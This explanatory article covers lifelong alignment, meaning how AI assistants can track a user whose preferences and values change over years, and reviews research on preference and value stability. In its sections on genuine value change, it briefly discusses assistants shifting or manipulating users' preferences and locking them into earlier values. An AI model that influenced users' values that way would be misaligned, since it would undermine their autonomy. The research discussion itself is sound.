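# Lifelong alignment between AI assistants and users whose values and circumstances change

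## What is lifelong alignment, and how does it differ from learning preferences once?

Lifelong alignment is the task of keeping an AI assistant's behaviour suited to one person as that person's circumstances, beliefs and values change. It is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. It has become a practical matter because assistants now remember earlier conversations and act for their users over months and years, including by making bookings, buying things and writing to other people. The usual alignment methods gather human judgements in one period, train a system on them and release it. Lifelong alignment concerns the time after release, as the person changes and the training data becomes out of date.

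### One user over five years

Maren, an invented user, is 31 when she sets up her assistant. She writes software for a large company, runs four evenings a week, goes to church on Sundays and hopes to manage a team one day. Over the first month she makes a few hundred choices between pairs of suggestions, and the assistant learns her preferences accurately from them. She prefers the cheapest flight, even at six in the morning, and a hotel near a running path. She likes blunt emails and vegetarian food, and she wants to see openings for managers. She also wants to pay into a savings plan every month and donate to the church's mission fund at Easter.

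In year two she takes a job as a team leader, learns within months that she dislikes managing people, and returns to technical work. In year three she has a daughter. In year four a doctor diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis, and running becomes painful. That same year she reads the small print of the savings plan and sees that the fee, which has never changed, is twice what she had assumed. In year five, after much reading and arguing with herself, she leaves the church.

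An assistant that still relies on what it learned about Maren in the first month now books her a flight that leaves before the nursery opens. It also forwards the manager jobs, picks the hotel by the running path, tops up the savings plan and drafts the Easter donation. All of these choices were once right. The assistant is still right to order the vegetarian meal and keep the emails blunt. These successes matter as much as the errors, because discarding everything the assistant had learned would also discard the preferences Maren still holds.

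A *preference* is a person's ranking of options at a given time, such as the early flight over the noon one. A *value* is a more general and lasting view of what matters, and it gives rise to many preferences. Maren's faith, for example, influenced both the donation and how she spent her Sundays. *Circumstances* are the facts of a person's life and surroundings, and a *life event*, such as the birth or the diagnosis, is a change in circumstances that may alter several preferences together. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are for a person, or by how good she considers them. The *user model* is whatever the assistant stores or infers about what its user wants, either as text in a memory or in trained weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). A *stale preference* is one that the user no longer has but the user model still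 contains, and Maren's user model contains five of them by year five.

*Alignment* is harder to define. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 research articles and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, likewise describe a process in which people and systems develop, maintain and repair a shared understanding. Both are proposals about how to use the word, and readers need not adopt them. A simpler definition is enough for a single user. An assistant is aligned with Maren to the extent that it acts in accordance with what she wants and values. This is difficult because the assistant has to act on what she wants now, using only evidence from the past.

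### Learning preferences once

The idea of learning what people want in one go is older than today's assistants. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan that people in the field once considered: take a large database of human behaviour, infer the reward function that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning), and train an AI to maximise that function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the standard method for language models, follows the same outline but learns from people's comparisons of outputs instead of their behaviour.

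1. **Collect comparisons.** For a request $x$, the person sees two outputs, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** People choose noisily, so the fit needs an assumption about the noise. The common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of a choice grows with the exponential of its utility. For two options this gives
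$$P(y \text{ over } y') = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{e^{\beta r(x,y)} + e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$
where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. If Maren chooses the early flight eight times out of ten, and $\beta$ is 1, the fit puts that flight $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, above the later one.
3. **Train on it.** The developer adjusts the assistant's policy $\pi$, its rule for producing outputs, so that the learned reward $\hat r$ is as high as possible on average over requests:
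$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]$$
4. **Deploy.** The assistant goes to work, and the reward model stays as it was.

Real systems differ from this sketch because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, developers nearly always pool comparisons from many people. These people judge whether an answer follows instructions or avoids harm, rather than reporting what they would want for themselves. RLHF therefore fits an assistant to a general standard of good answers, and anything particular to Maren has to come from another source, such as a profile or a memory. If the assistant fills in that profile in the first month and never updates it, it has still learned Maren's preferences only once.

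*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) lists static preferences first among the assumptions in the training objective above, which has no symbol for time. Suppose Maren prefers the early flight in eight of ten comparisons in year one and in two of ten in year five. A developer who pools the data gets ten out of twenty, so the fitted gap between the flights is zero. The reward model then represents Maren as indifferent to when she flies, though she had a preference in both years. If year one supplied two hundred comparisons and year five only ten, the fit would stay close to her old ranking and the new one would look like noise.

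Another assumption is that users are asked at the right time. People usually rate an answer before they have used it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks for a rating straight after a conversation with a chatbot and again when an email on the same topic suggests that the user may have acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two. Ratings of trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then heard from a colleague that the policy was no longer in force. The evidence is thin because the 71 pairs came from eight people and so are not independent observations, over two thirds of the recorded conversations concerned homework, and the result for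 trust (p = .045) is one of five tests and would not be significant after correction for multiple testing. Still, it illustrates that a rating can depend on when somebody asks for it. According to the participants, the main thing that had changed between ratings was what they knew.

One-time learning also treats a user's statement as permanent. Long and Chilton imagine a traveller who tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent records this trade-off, and the traveller accepts it a few times because accepting is easy. A remark about one trip has then become the rule for every trip, even after a short journey to the airport has come to matter more to the traveller. Repeated acceptance looks like confirmation in the data, but it may only reflect convenience.

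The last assumption is that the assistant does not change the person's ranking. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) models sequential decisions in which the person's reward function can change, including through the AI's actions.

Learning preferences once can work for narrow or short-term tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of this approach, accept it for jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily say how much comfort is worth how much money. They also consider it reasonable to assume that preferences stay fixed over short periods. Problems arise when an assistant uses the same method for years and across every part of a user's life.

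### What changes when a person changes

Saying that someone's preferences have changed can mean quite different things. Lang and van der Torre's *From Belief Change to Preference Change* illustrates the differences with everyday examples. A diner who wants the sushi on her plate stops wanting it when she learns that the fish is old, because her beliefs have changed. A woman who wants a walk stays in when it starts to rain, because the world has changed. When someone tires of a favourite mustard and switches to another brand, the person has changed.

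In the sushi and rain examples, Lang and van der Torre argue that the underlying ranking has not changed. The diner may eat or not eat, and the fish may be fresh or old, which gives four possible situations. Both before and after the news, she ranks eating fresh fish highest, not eating next, and eating old fish lowest. The news changes only which situations she thinks are likely. She used to compare not eating with eating fresh fish and now compares it with eating old fish, so her preference for "eat" over "don't eat" flips.

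Lang and van der Torre, writing about logic, remark that whether preferences over situations change can depend on how finely the language describes the situations. The same is true of user models. Suppose one records that Maren "likes early flights". When her daughter starts nursery, that entry becomes wrong, and Maren's preferences seem to have changed. The entry "takes the cheapest flight that fits around her obligations" would still be true, and the assistant would only need to learn that the nursery opens at half past seven.

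Maren's five years contain the cases in the logicians' list and one more. The arthritis changed the world she lives in. She learned more about the savings fee, though the fee itself stayed the same. When she discovered that she dislikes managing people, she learned something about her own wants. Leaving the church was a change of values. The birth of her daughter is hard to place, much like another of Lang and van der Torre's examples, in which a woman looking for a flat cares most about price until she wins ten million dollars in a lottery, and then cares most about quality. Whether such a change is in the world or in the woman depends on where one draws the line between them. A child takes away free evenings, which is a change in circumstances, and may also change what a parent thinks evenings are for.

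The changes on the list may not all be changes of information. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could explain even addiction and fashion. If they were right, an assistant would only need to keep its facts current. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, gives reasons to doubt this. Formal models that explain preference change through changes in belief work only under strong constraints; the best-known one, by Richard Jeffrey, requires that the person's evaluation of each complete possible world never changes. The ideas of refining a taste or restraining oneself are also hard to understand unless the motivation itself can change. Maren's loss of faith could be described as a new belief about whether God exists, and that may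 be enough to explain the change in her Easter donation, but it explains her new view of what makes a life go well much less adequately.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the distinction that matters most for an assistant, between preference changes that come from learning and what they call genuine value change. People learn when they get better information about the world, find out what they enjoy, or, in a more ambitious extension, think harder about what they already value. Genuine value change can happen through drift, through volition, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it better, or through transformation, as when someone adopts a new way of life. They add the troubling case of people whose preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings.

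Learning is easier to handle because it leaves a fixed target. If Maren is only finding things out, there is an answer to what she would prefer if she knew more, and the assistant can aim at it even before she reaches it. By her own standards, her later preference also corrects the one behind the old savings plan. If the assistant guesses the target wrong, more evidence will reduce the error. Finding the target is still not easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no simple way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

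When a person's values genuinely change, an assistant no longer has a fixed set of preferences to learn. Suppose Maren knew every relevant fact at both 31 and 36, but would give to the mission fund at only one of those ages. Neither preference is better informed. The assistant could serve her current preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this risks shifting or manipulating them. It could instead combine her preferences at different ages, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give each age. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul to add a problem of foresight: an assistant mostly has no access to the experiences that transform a person's values, so if it anchors her to her present values, it may keep her from having such experiences at all. The result is *value lock-in*, in which an assistant keeps a person at earlier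 values that she would otherwise have revised.

### The two approaches side by side

| | One-time preference learning | Lifelong alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One ranking, which the method treats as permanent | What the person wants and values as she changes |
| Data | Comparisons from one period, mostly immediate reactions | A dated record of choices, corrections, life events and second thoughts |
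| Timing of updates | None after deployment, short of a complete refit | Whenever evidence of a change arrives |
| Role of the user | Source of labels | Someone who can inspect, correct and withdraw entries, and who answers questions |
| Test of success | Agreement with other choices from the same period | Fit after a change, with the unchanged parts intact |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would dispute the target in both columns of the table. They hold that an individual's preferences are too unstable and context-dependent for an assistant to align with, and that it should align instead with an ideal of good assistance, which includes respect for the user's values and room for them to grow. They grant that such an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so the other rows of the table would still apply.

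Chen and colleagues build the contrast into the mathematics. They replace the score for a single output with a score for a whole course of interaction $\tau$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $a_t^{H}$ and $a_t^{AI}$ are what the person and the AI do at step $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before. Because the reward depends on the history, the same flight can score well in year one and badly in year five. A clarifying question that mildly annoys the user can also be the better choice if it improves what happens afterward. But because the reward can depend on the past in any way, it can represent any pattern of change, which leaves open which of Maren's conflicting rankings the function should contain.

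Tests for lifelong alignment are underdeveloped. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observe that alignment research has so far concentrated on risks visible at one point in time, while many risks build up across sessions. A user's mention of depressive thoughts may be an isolated remark or the latest in a worsening series, and evaluators cannot tell which from that conversation alone. In *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 400 papers and found significant gaps in the design of long-term interaction and in the modelling of human values.

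### Why updates must be incremental and interactive

In year one Maren ranked running above swimming and swimming above cycling. One evening in year five she asks for a cycling route, at an hour when she would once have gone for a run. Assume the assistant takes this as a real change and puts cycling above running. It still has to do something with swimming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with three brands of mustard: one reversed pair does not settle the rest of the order. Three orders fit what Maren has done:

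- cycling, running, swimming
- swimming, cycling, running
- cycling, swimming, running

Logicians' standard approach to such choices is to change as little as possible. *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan, 2015) applies this approach to preferences. It draws on the theory of belief revision, which studies how to absorb new information while giving up no more of the old than necessary. This is the *incremental* requirement, under which an assistant revises the preferences that have changed and keeps the rest. When the user stops running, for example, the assistant keeps the preferences for vegetarian meals and blunt emails.

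If we count reversed pairs, minimal change rules out the last order on the list, which reverses all three, but leaves the others tied at two each. If running has dropped to the bottom because Maren's joints hurt, the assistant should suggest the pool next time. If cycling has risen to the top because she has come to love it, running is still her second choice. Her request is the same in both cases, but a single question would show which one applies. This is the argument for the *interactive* requirement, since some changes are invisible or ambiguous unless somebody asks the user.

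An incremental update should cover all the preferences that a change affects. When Maren leaves the church, the assistant needs to reconsider the donation, the Sunday reminders and perhaps the tone of a condolence letter. Similarly, the diagnosis affects the choice of hotels as well as exercise. If the user model stores these as unrelated facts, the assistant will correct one and keep making the same mistake with the others. To revise only the affected preferences, it needs a record of the values and circumstances each preference depends on.

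An assistant might keep up with a user's changing values by learning faster, without asking questions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* notes that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to a person's past selves, and suggests rapid updates as a simple way to prevent some lock-in. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about this, since people make short-term compromises and later return to their values. Its example is an employee who values transparency but follows a manager's instructions to withhold information from a client during a negotiation.

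No single learning speed suits both the employee and the convert. Suppose a user model moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. If the fraction is one half, three compromises move it seven eighths of the way to "does not care about transparency". If the fraction is one twentieth, the same three move it only 14 percent of the way, but a genuine change takes 45 observations to register at 90 percent. Maren gives to the mission fund once a year, so the model would need 45 years of her donations. The employee and the convert differ in the reasons for their behaviour, which a count of observations does not include.

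The assistant also can't wait for users to announce that their values have changed. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) reports that values deeply shaped users' judgements but rarely came up explicitly, and became visible through moments of breakdown or discomfort. Maren is unlikely to tell her software that she has lost her faith. The first sign may be that she deletes the draft of the Easter donation, but she would also delete it if money were tight that month. Long and Chilton suggest that systems let users edit stored preferences and permissions, and occasionally ask whether an old arrangement should continue, such as the $100 airport trade-off for future trips. Questions take up the user's attention, so the assistant needs a working channel to the user but doesn't need to use it constantly.

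In an assistance game, an established framework that *AssistanceZero* presents as an alternative to RLHF, the assistant and the user act in a shared environment under a shared reward function. The assistant starts out uncertain what that function is, which makes questions worth asking. In the standard version, though, the user's reward function stays the same for the whole game, so the assistant's uncertainty only shrinks. The game therefore explains why an assistant should ask Maren about the donation in year one, but not why it should ask again in year five.

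### Two uses of one name

"Lifelong alignment" has a second meaning in the research literature that is easy to confuse with the first. Machine-learning researchers often use "lifelong" to describe a system that keeps learning through a series of tasks, so the word refers to the system's life rather than the user's. The announcement for *Lifelong Agents*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes systems that learn, align and evolve across their operational lifespan. *LifeAlign* (2025) offers a method for aligning one model on a sequence of preference tasks without losing what it learned from earlier ones. *ProgressGym* (2024) defines lifelong algorithms as ordinary alignment repeated at every time step, with each round either building on the model from the previous round or starting again from the original model.

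An assistant can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. A developer could train a model on a dozen preference tasks, from general helpfulness to medicine and law, without it forgetting any of them, and it would still have learned nothing about Maren. But an assistant whose weights never change could keep up with changes in her values and circumstances for five years if its text memory were good enough. The technical problems overlap when the model of the user is stored in trained weights, because every update for Maren risks damaging something else the assistant has learned.

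The terms static and dynamic alignment distinguish between a fixed target and one that can change. Under static alignment, the instruction "support the causes Maren cares about" refers to the causes she cared about when she gave it, including the mission fund. Dynamic alignment takes it to mean whatever causes she cares about when the assistant acts, so the assistant has to keep checking what they are. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that alignment should govern how a person's preferences develop over time, because AI systems help to shape that development. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* instead uses "dynamic" for AI systems whose own aims change during their lifetime, and for the design of a rule that would guide those aims towards human values. An assistant for Maren need not be dynamic in that sense. It could always keep the single aim of serving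 what she currently wants and values, and its behaviour would still have to change whenever her wants or values did.

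## How much do people's preferences and values change?

Suppose Maren picks an early flight in March and a later one in April. She may have changed her mind, or she may have been tired, misread a departure time or never cared much which flight she took. An assistant should adapt to a change of mind but treat differences due to the other causes as noise.

Researchers separate change from noise by asking the same people the same questions at short and long intervals. Suppose they score a group of people twice, $t$ years apart. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation they observe is roughly

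$$\rho_{\text{observed}}(t) = R \times S(t)$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the questionnaire, meaning the correlation it would give if nobody had changed, and $S(t)$ is the correlation between people's true positions at the two times. Noise lowers the observed correlation by the same factor at every interval, while change lowers it further as the interval grows. A single retest cannot separate the two, because a correlation of 0.5 could come from a poor questionnaire or from changeable people.

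### Two weeks of hard choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. There were five sessions, about two days apart, and people who completed all of them took a little over eight days on average. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

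Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that people would not recognise them. *Response stability* is the share of showings on which a person gave their more frequent answer to a pair. Someone who chooses patient A on eight showings out of ten scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. A person who tossed a coin every time would score about 0.62 over ten showings, since chance nearly always makes one answer more frequent. That person would depart from their usual answer about 38% of the time, so a rate of 20% is about half as unstable as guessing.

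Keswani and colleagues argue that this instability is more than random noise because it was related to how people made their decisions. Participants were less stable on pairs that were close calls by their own standards, when they weighed more features and, to a modest degree, when they took longer to answer. But the link with close calls is weak evidence, because noise alone would produce it. Under the Boltzmann rule for noisy choice, a person with a fixed ranking reverses more often as the options get closer. With $\beta = 1$, a person facing a reward gap of 2.75 gives the less frequent answer 6% of the time. Maren's first-month gap between the early and late flights is about half that size, so she would give the less frequent answer 20% of the time even if her preferences stayed the same. The measure also pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different days. Comparing the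 two would show whether anything happened between sessions.

*Model stability* comes closer to measuring change. For each session, the researchers used the person's 60 answers to fit a statistical model of how that person weighs the eight features. They then had the models from two sessions choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs, and scored how often the models agreed, correcting for chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which constant noise would not cause. But the correlation was −0.12, so the interval accounts for only about 1% of the variation. Eight weights estimated from 60 noisy answers will also differ between sessions even if the person's values don't change.

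The instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 participants in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. Part of this gap follows from how the groups were defined, since no model can predict inconsistent answers well. In three of four tests, models trained on one session also made more errors on the unstable group the further ahead they predicted. This rise is better evidence of change than the gap between groups, because constant noise would produce a constant error rate. However, growing carelessness in the later sessions could also explain the rise.

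The participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could have two opposite implications for an assistant. They may have been getting tired, in which case it should keep to their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should use the later ones. Repeated questioning may also create some of the consistency seen in people's answers. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learning from choices alone is fundamentally limited here, because choices don't include the reasons behind them.

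### Thirteen weeks and a planned event

The best data on everyday preferences come from Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, who needed to know how often the simulated users in their benchmark for AI models should change. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as spicy food, crowds, hard exercise and competition. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then named and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

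For 470 events that had happened or were under way, the researchers had all six ratings from both surveys. After 17.5% of these events (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%), between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. It would be easy to conclude that a life event typically shifts a preference by 3.64 points, but the average includes only moves that had already reached three, on a scale where the largest possible move is six. Li and colleagues also give the results for other cut-offs:

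| Smallest move that counts | Events with two to five such moves | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

The average is about half a point above the cut-off in every row, so it mostly reflects the cut-off the researchers chose and doesn't estimate how much a typical event changes a typical preference. They set the cut-off at three points to capture large changes, which suits a benchmark that replaces one preference with a clearly different one.

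A bigger problem with the 17.5% figure is that Li and colleagues report no comparison with periods in which nothing happened. Ratings on a seven-point scale vary even without an event. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for reasons unrelated to the event, and the six ratings moved independently, noise alone would produce the whole 17.5%. If the chance were 8%, noise would produce just under 8%, and events would account for the rest of the 17.5%. The dataset should allow a better estimate, because participants also re-rated preferences tied to events that they had delayed or cancelled. Comparing against these ratings would be far better than having no comparison, though imperfect because a cancelled holiday is an event too.

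The sample also limits how far the figure applies. Participants chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower. The events were planned, so the figure doesn't cover unexpected ones such as diagnoses and redundancies. Almost 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and 159 of the 160 were under 40.

### Values and personality over years

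Most long-term research on values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that the scheme arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The values form four groups. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Researchers look at how a person ranks the values against each other. Maren's churchgoing would count towards tradition, and her donation perhaps towards benevolence.

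"Stable" has several meanings in this research. *Rank-order stability* is high when people keep their positions relative to one another, for example when the most tradition-minded person in a group is still the most tradition-minded ten years later. *Mean-level change* is a shift in the group's average. People's relative positions can change even when the average barely does. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports that average extraversion hardly moved over six years (0.04 standard deviations), yet students' scores at the start and end correlated at only 0.55. Some had become more outgoing and others less, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. *Profile stability* compares the order of one person's own values at two times, which is closest to what an assistant with a single user needs to know.

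*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and the correlation over the full 12 years was 0.44. The 12-year correlation would be close to zero if people rearranged their values every year or two, as the 0.53 alone might suggest.

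The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much of the apparent change was noise. The one-year correlation was 0.532 and the twelve-year correlation was 0.441. If true positions lose the same fraction of their correlation each year, these figures imply a reliability of about 0.54 and a true twelve-year correlation of about 0.81. Most of the apparent instability was therefore already present after one year. The calculation rests on two numbers and assumes constant reliability, so the estimates are too rough to trust to two decimal places. Some real change remains, because a true correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in people's later positions unexplained by their earlier ones.

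Other studies also suggest that noise accounts for much of the low Dutch figure. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, found correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77 over four-year gaps among people mostly in their twenties, an age at which values should be less settled. The questionnaire they used probably explains much of the difference. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite an average correlation of 0.75 for retests only six weeks apart, and few people's values can have changed much in that time. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* reports that ratings by people who knew the participants were no less stable over three years than self-ratings. This is some evidence that questionnaires don't just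 pick up a self-image that people repeat, though acquaintances can also hold on to an old picture of someone.

People differ a great deal in how much their values change. Leijen and colleagues found an average profile stability of 0.61 over 12 years, where 1 means that a person's values kept exactly the same order. The average was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, and a quarter of all participants scored 0.47 or less. Measurement noise also lowers these figures, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between generations.

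Average values also changed most among younger people. At the start, millennials valued stimulation far more than the oldest generation did, but about two thirds of that gap closed within 12 years in the growth model that Leijen and colleagues fitted. In two German panels spanning 18 and 26 years, Smallenbroek and colleagues found that all four groups of values kept changing up to about age 40, although many theorists had assumed that values settle in early adulthood. People who answer every survey for 12 years, as those in the Dutch sample did, may be unusually steady, so Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalysed the same panel with 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, including those who had dropped out. They again found change within individuals, and more of it at younger ages.

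The direction of change is less consistent. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) studied 3,962 adults in New Zealand over three years. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, older New Zealanders gave more weight to conservation values than younger ones did, but individuals gave these values less weight over that period. A developer who compared 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds to predict how a user's conservation values would change would have got the direction wrong.

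Personality studies have the largest samples. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panel studies with 166,971 people from four countries and tracked the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) alongside nearly 30 other variables. Average trait levels changed by only 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations a year, but by age 90, average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower than at 15, and conscientiousness was 0.48 higher.

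Such averages can hide changes in individual people's religion. Average church attendance was almost the same at 90 as at 15, and when Wright and colleagues added up all the yearly ups and downs, the importance of religion had changed least of the 32 variables. Maren's departure from the church would not change these figures if someone else her age joined one.

### After a life event

An assistant could use major life events as a signal that a user has changed if large changes follow such events, but the evidence that they do is weak, at least for personality. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) compared four systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Five effects appeared in three of them, including a rise in conscientiousness after starting work, but none appeared in all four. Two of the reviews reported opposite effects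 of a new relationship on agreeableness. The most recent meta-analysis, with 196,256 people, found only small effects.

This research has the same problem as the HorizonBench data. In one of the four meta-analyses, two thirds of the studies had no comparison group of people who had not experienced the event. People tend to start their first job at an age when conscientiousness is rising anyway, so the effects of growing older can be mistaken for effects of the job. Oeltjen and Kandler followed 623 people over four years and also collected ratings from people who knew them. The effects they found depended on age, gender, how the person saw the event, how long ago it had happened and who did the rating. They suggest that this variation explains why earlier studies disagree. That is plausible, but chance findings would also vary in this way, so the particular effects need replication.

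Some studies link events to changes in values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu list migration, raising children, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic as such events, but note that this research covers only short periods of people's lives. People also choose many of their life events. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that measured police trainees' values before training and nine months later. It suggests that people who already hold a value strongly are more likely to develop it further. Someone who takes a manager's job may have been growing more ambitious for years, but comparing surveys from before and after the promotion would make the job look like the cause.

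Life events can strongly affect individuals even when their average effects are weak. If one new parent becomes more cautious and another bolder, the changes can cancel out in the average. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* makes the general point that people differ in how their personalities develop. Questionnaires about traits and values also don't measure the most predictable consequence of a life event, a change in what is practical, as with Maren's early flight. An assistant that knows about an event can therefore infer that some preferences have probably changed, but beyond the practical consequences, it has little basis for predicting which ones or in what direction.

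### Do people foresee their own changes?

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people can't predict how they will change. Their participants reported having changed a good deal over the past ten years but expected to change much less over the next ten, as though their development had just finished. The psychologists called this the *end of history illusion*. If they are right, users may not be able to help an assistant plan for how they will change.

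Later work questions how general the pattern is and whether it is an illusion. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected to change less in the future than they remembered changing in the past. This held for personality, basic values and the person as a whole. Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The difference seems to arise because British participants felt more distant from their past selves and took that distance as a sign of change.

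*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers another explanation, that its participants may have been applying a fairly accurate idea of how people develop. The participants, aged 18 to 40, thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years and expected no further change in either trait over the next ten. This roughly matches research on ageing, which finds that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off.

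Both sides of this debate compare remembered change with expected change. A gap between the two can mean that people underestimate future change, exaggerate past change, or both. A proper test would record people's predictions and then measure the same people later. The HorizonBench participants forecast their own ratings for every later survey, but Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the forecasts were. Wright and colleagues compared beliefs about change with measured change, but only for people in general. The 887 Americans they surveyed rated the Big Five personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on a list of 25 characteristics, while in the panels these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. This suggests that people underestimate change in personality, but it doesn't show that Maren would be wrong about herself.

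### Fast and slow layers

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. Wants change fastest. Hunger or arousal can alter them within hours, and people who plan to wait for a larger reward often take the smaller one when the time comes to choose. Ratings of everyday preferences can move several points in two weeks, though an unknown share of that movement is noise. Values change over years and decades, and faster before 40 than after. The studies above offer little direct evidence about identity, which includes Maren's sense of herself as a runner or a believer.

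Values change slowly partly because they are broad. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, which compares people of different ages, openness to change was lower among older people. Within that category, hedonism declined steadily with age, while self-direction and stimulation stayed mostly flat. *Personality Stability and Change (2022)* likewise found narrow traits less stable than broad ones, although the shorter scales used for narrow traits are also noisier. Maren could rate helping others as highly at 36 as she did at 31 and still stop giving to the mission fund. A user model built on values would need fewer updates than one built on specific preferences, but it would also settle fewer of an assistant's choices.

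None of these studies tracks everyday preferences over the years that matter most for a long-term assistant. The HorizonBench surveys stop after 13 weeks, and the panels that run for years don't ask about anything as concrete as a flight or a hotel. A study that filled the gap would follow everyday preferences and values in the same people for several years, with short retests to measure noise, a comparison group for life events, and questions about why answers had changed. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) did part of this for personality. It compared 1,795 Americans' traits in adolescence and 50 years later, and used separate samples, one of them a short-term study of 38 people, to check the scales and estimate measurement error. None of the long panels records whether participants used an AI assistant, so their figures cannot show how much people change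 when one advises them every day.

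## When a person changes, which of their preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should act on once those preferences have changed. More data would not answer this, because an assistant with a perfect record of what Alice wanted on every day of her life would still have to choose between her two instructions.

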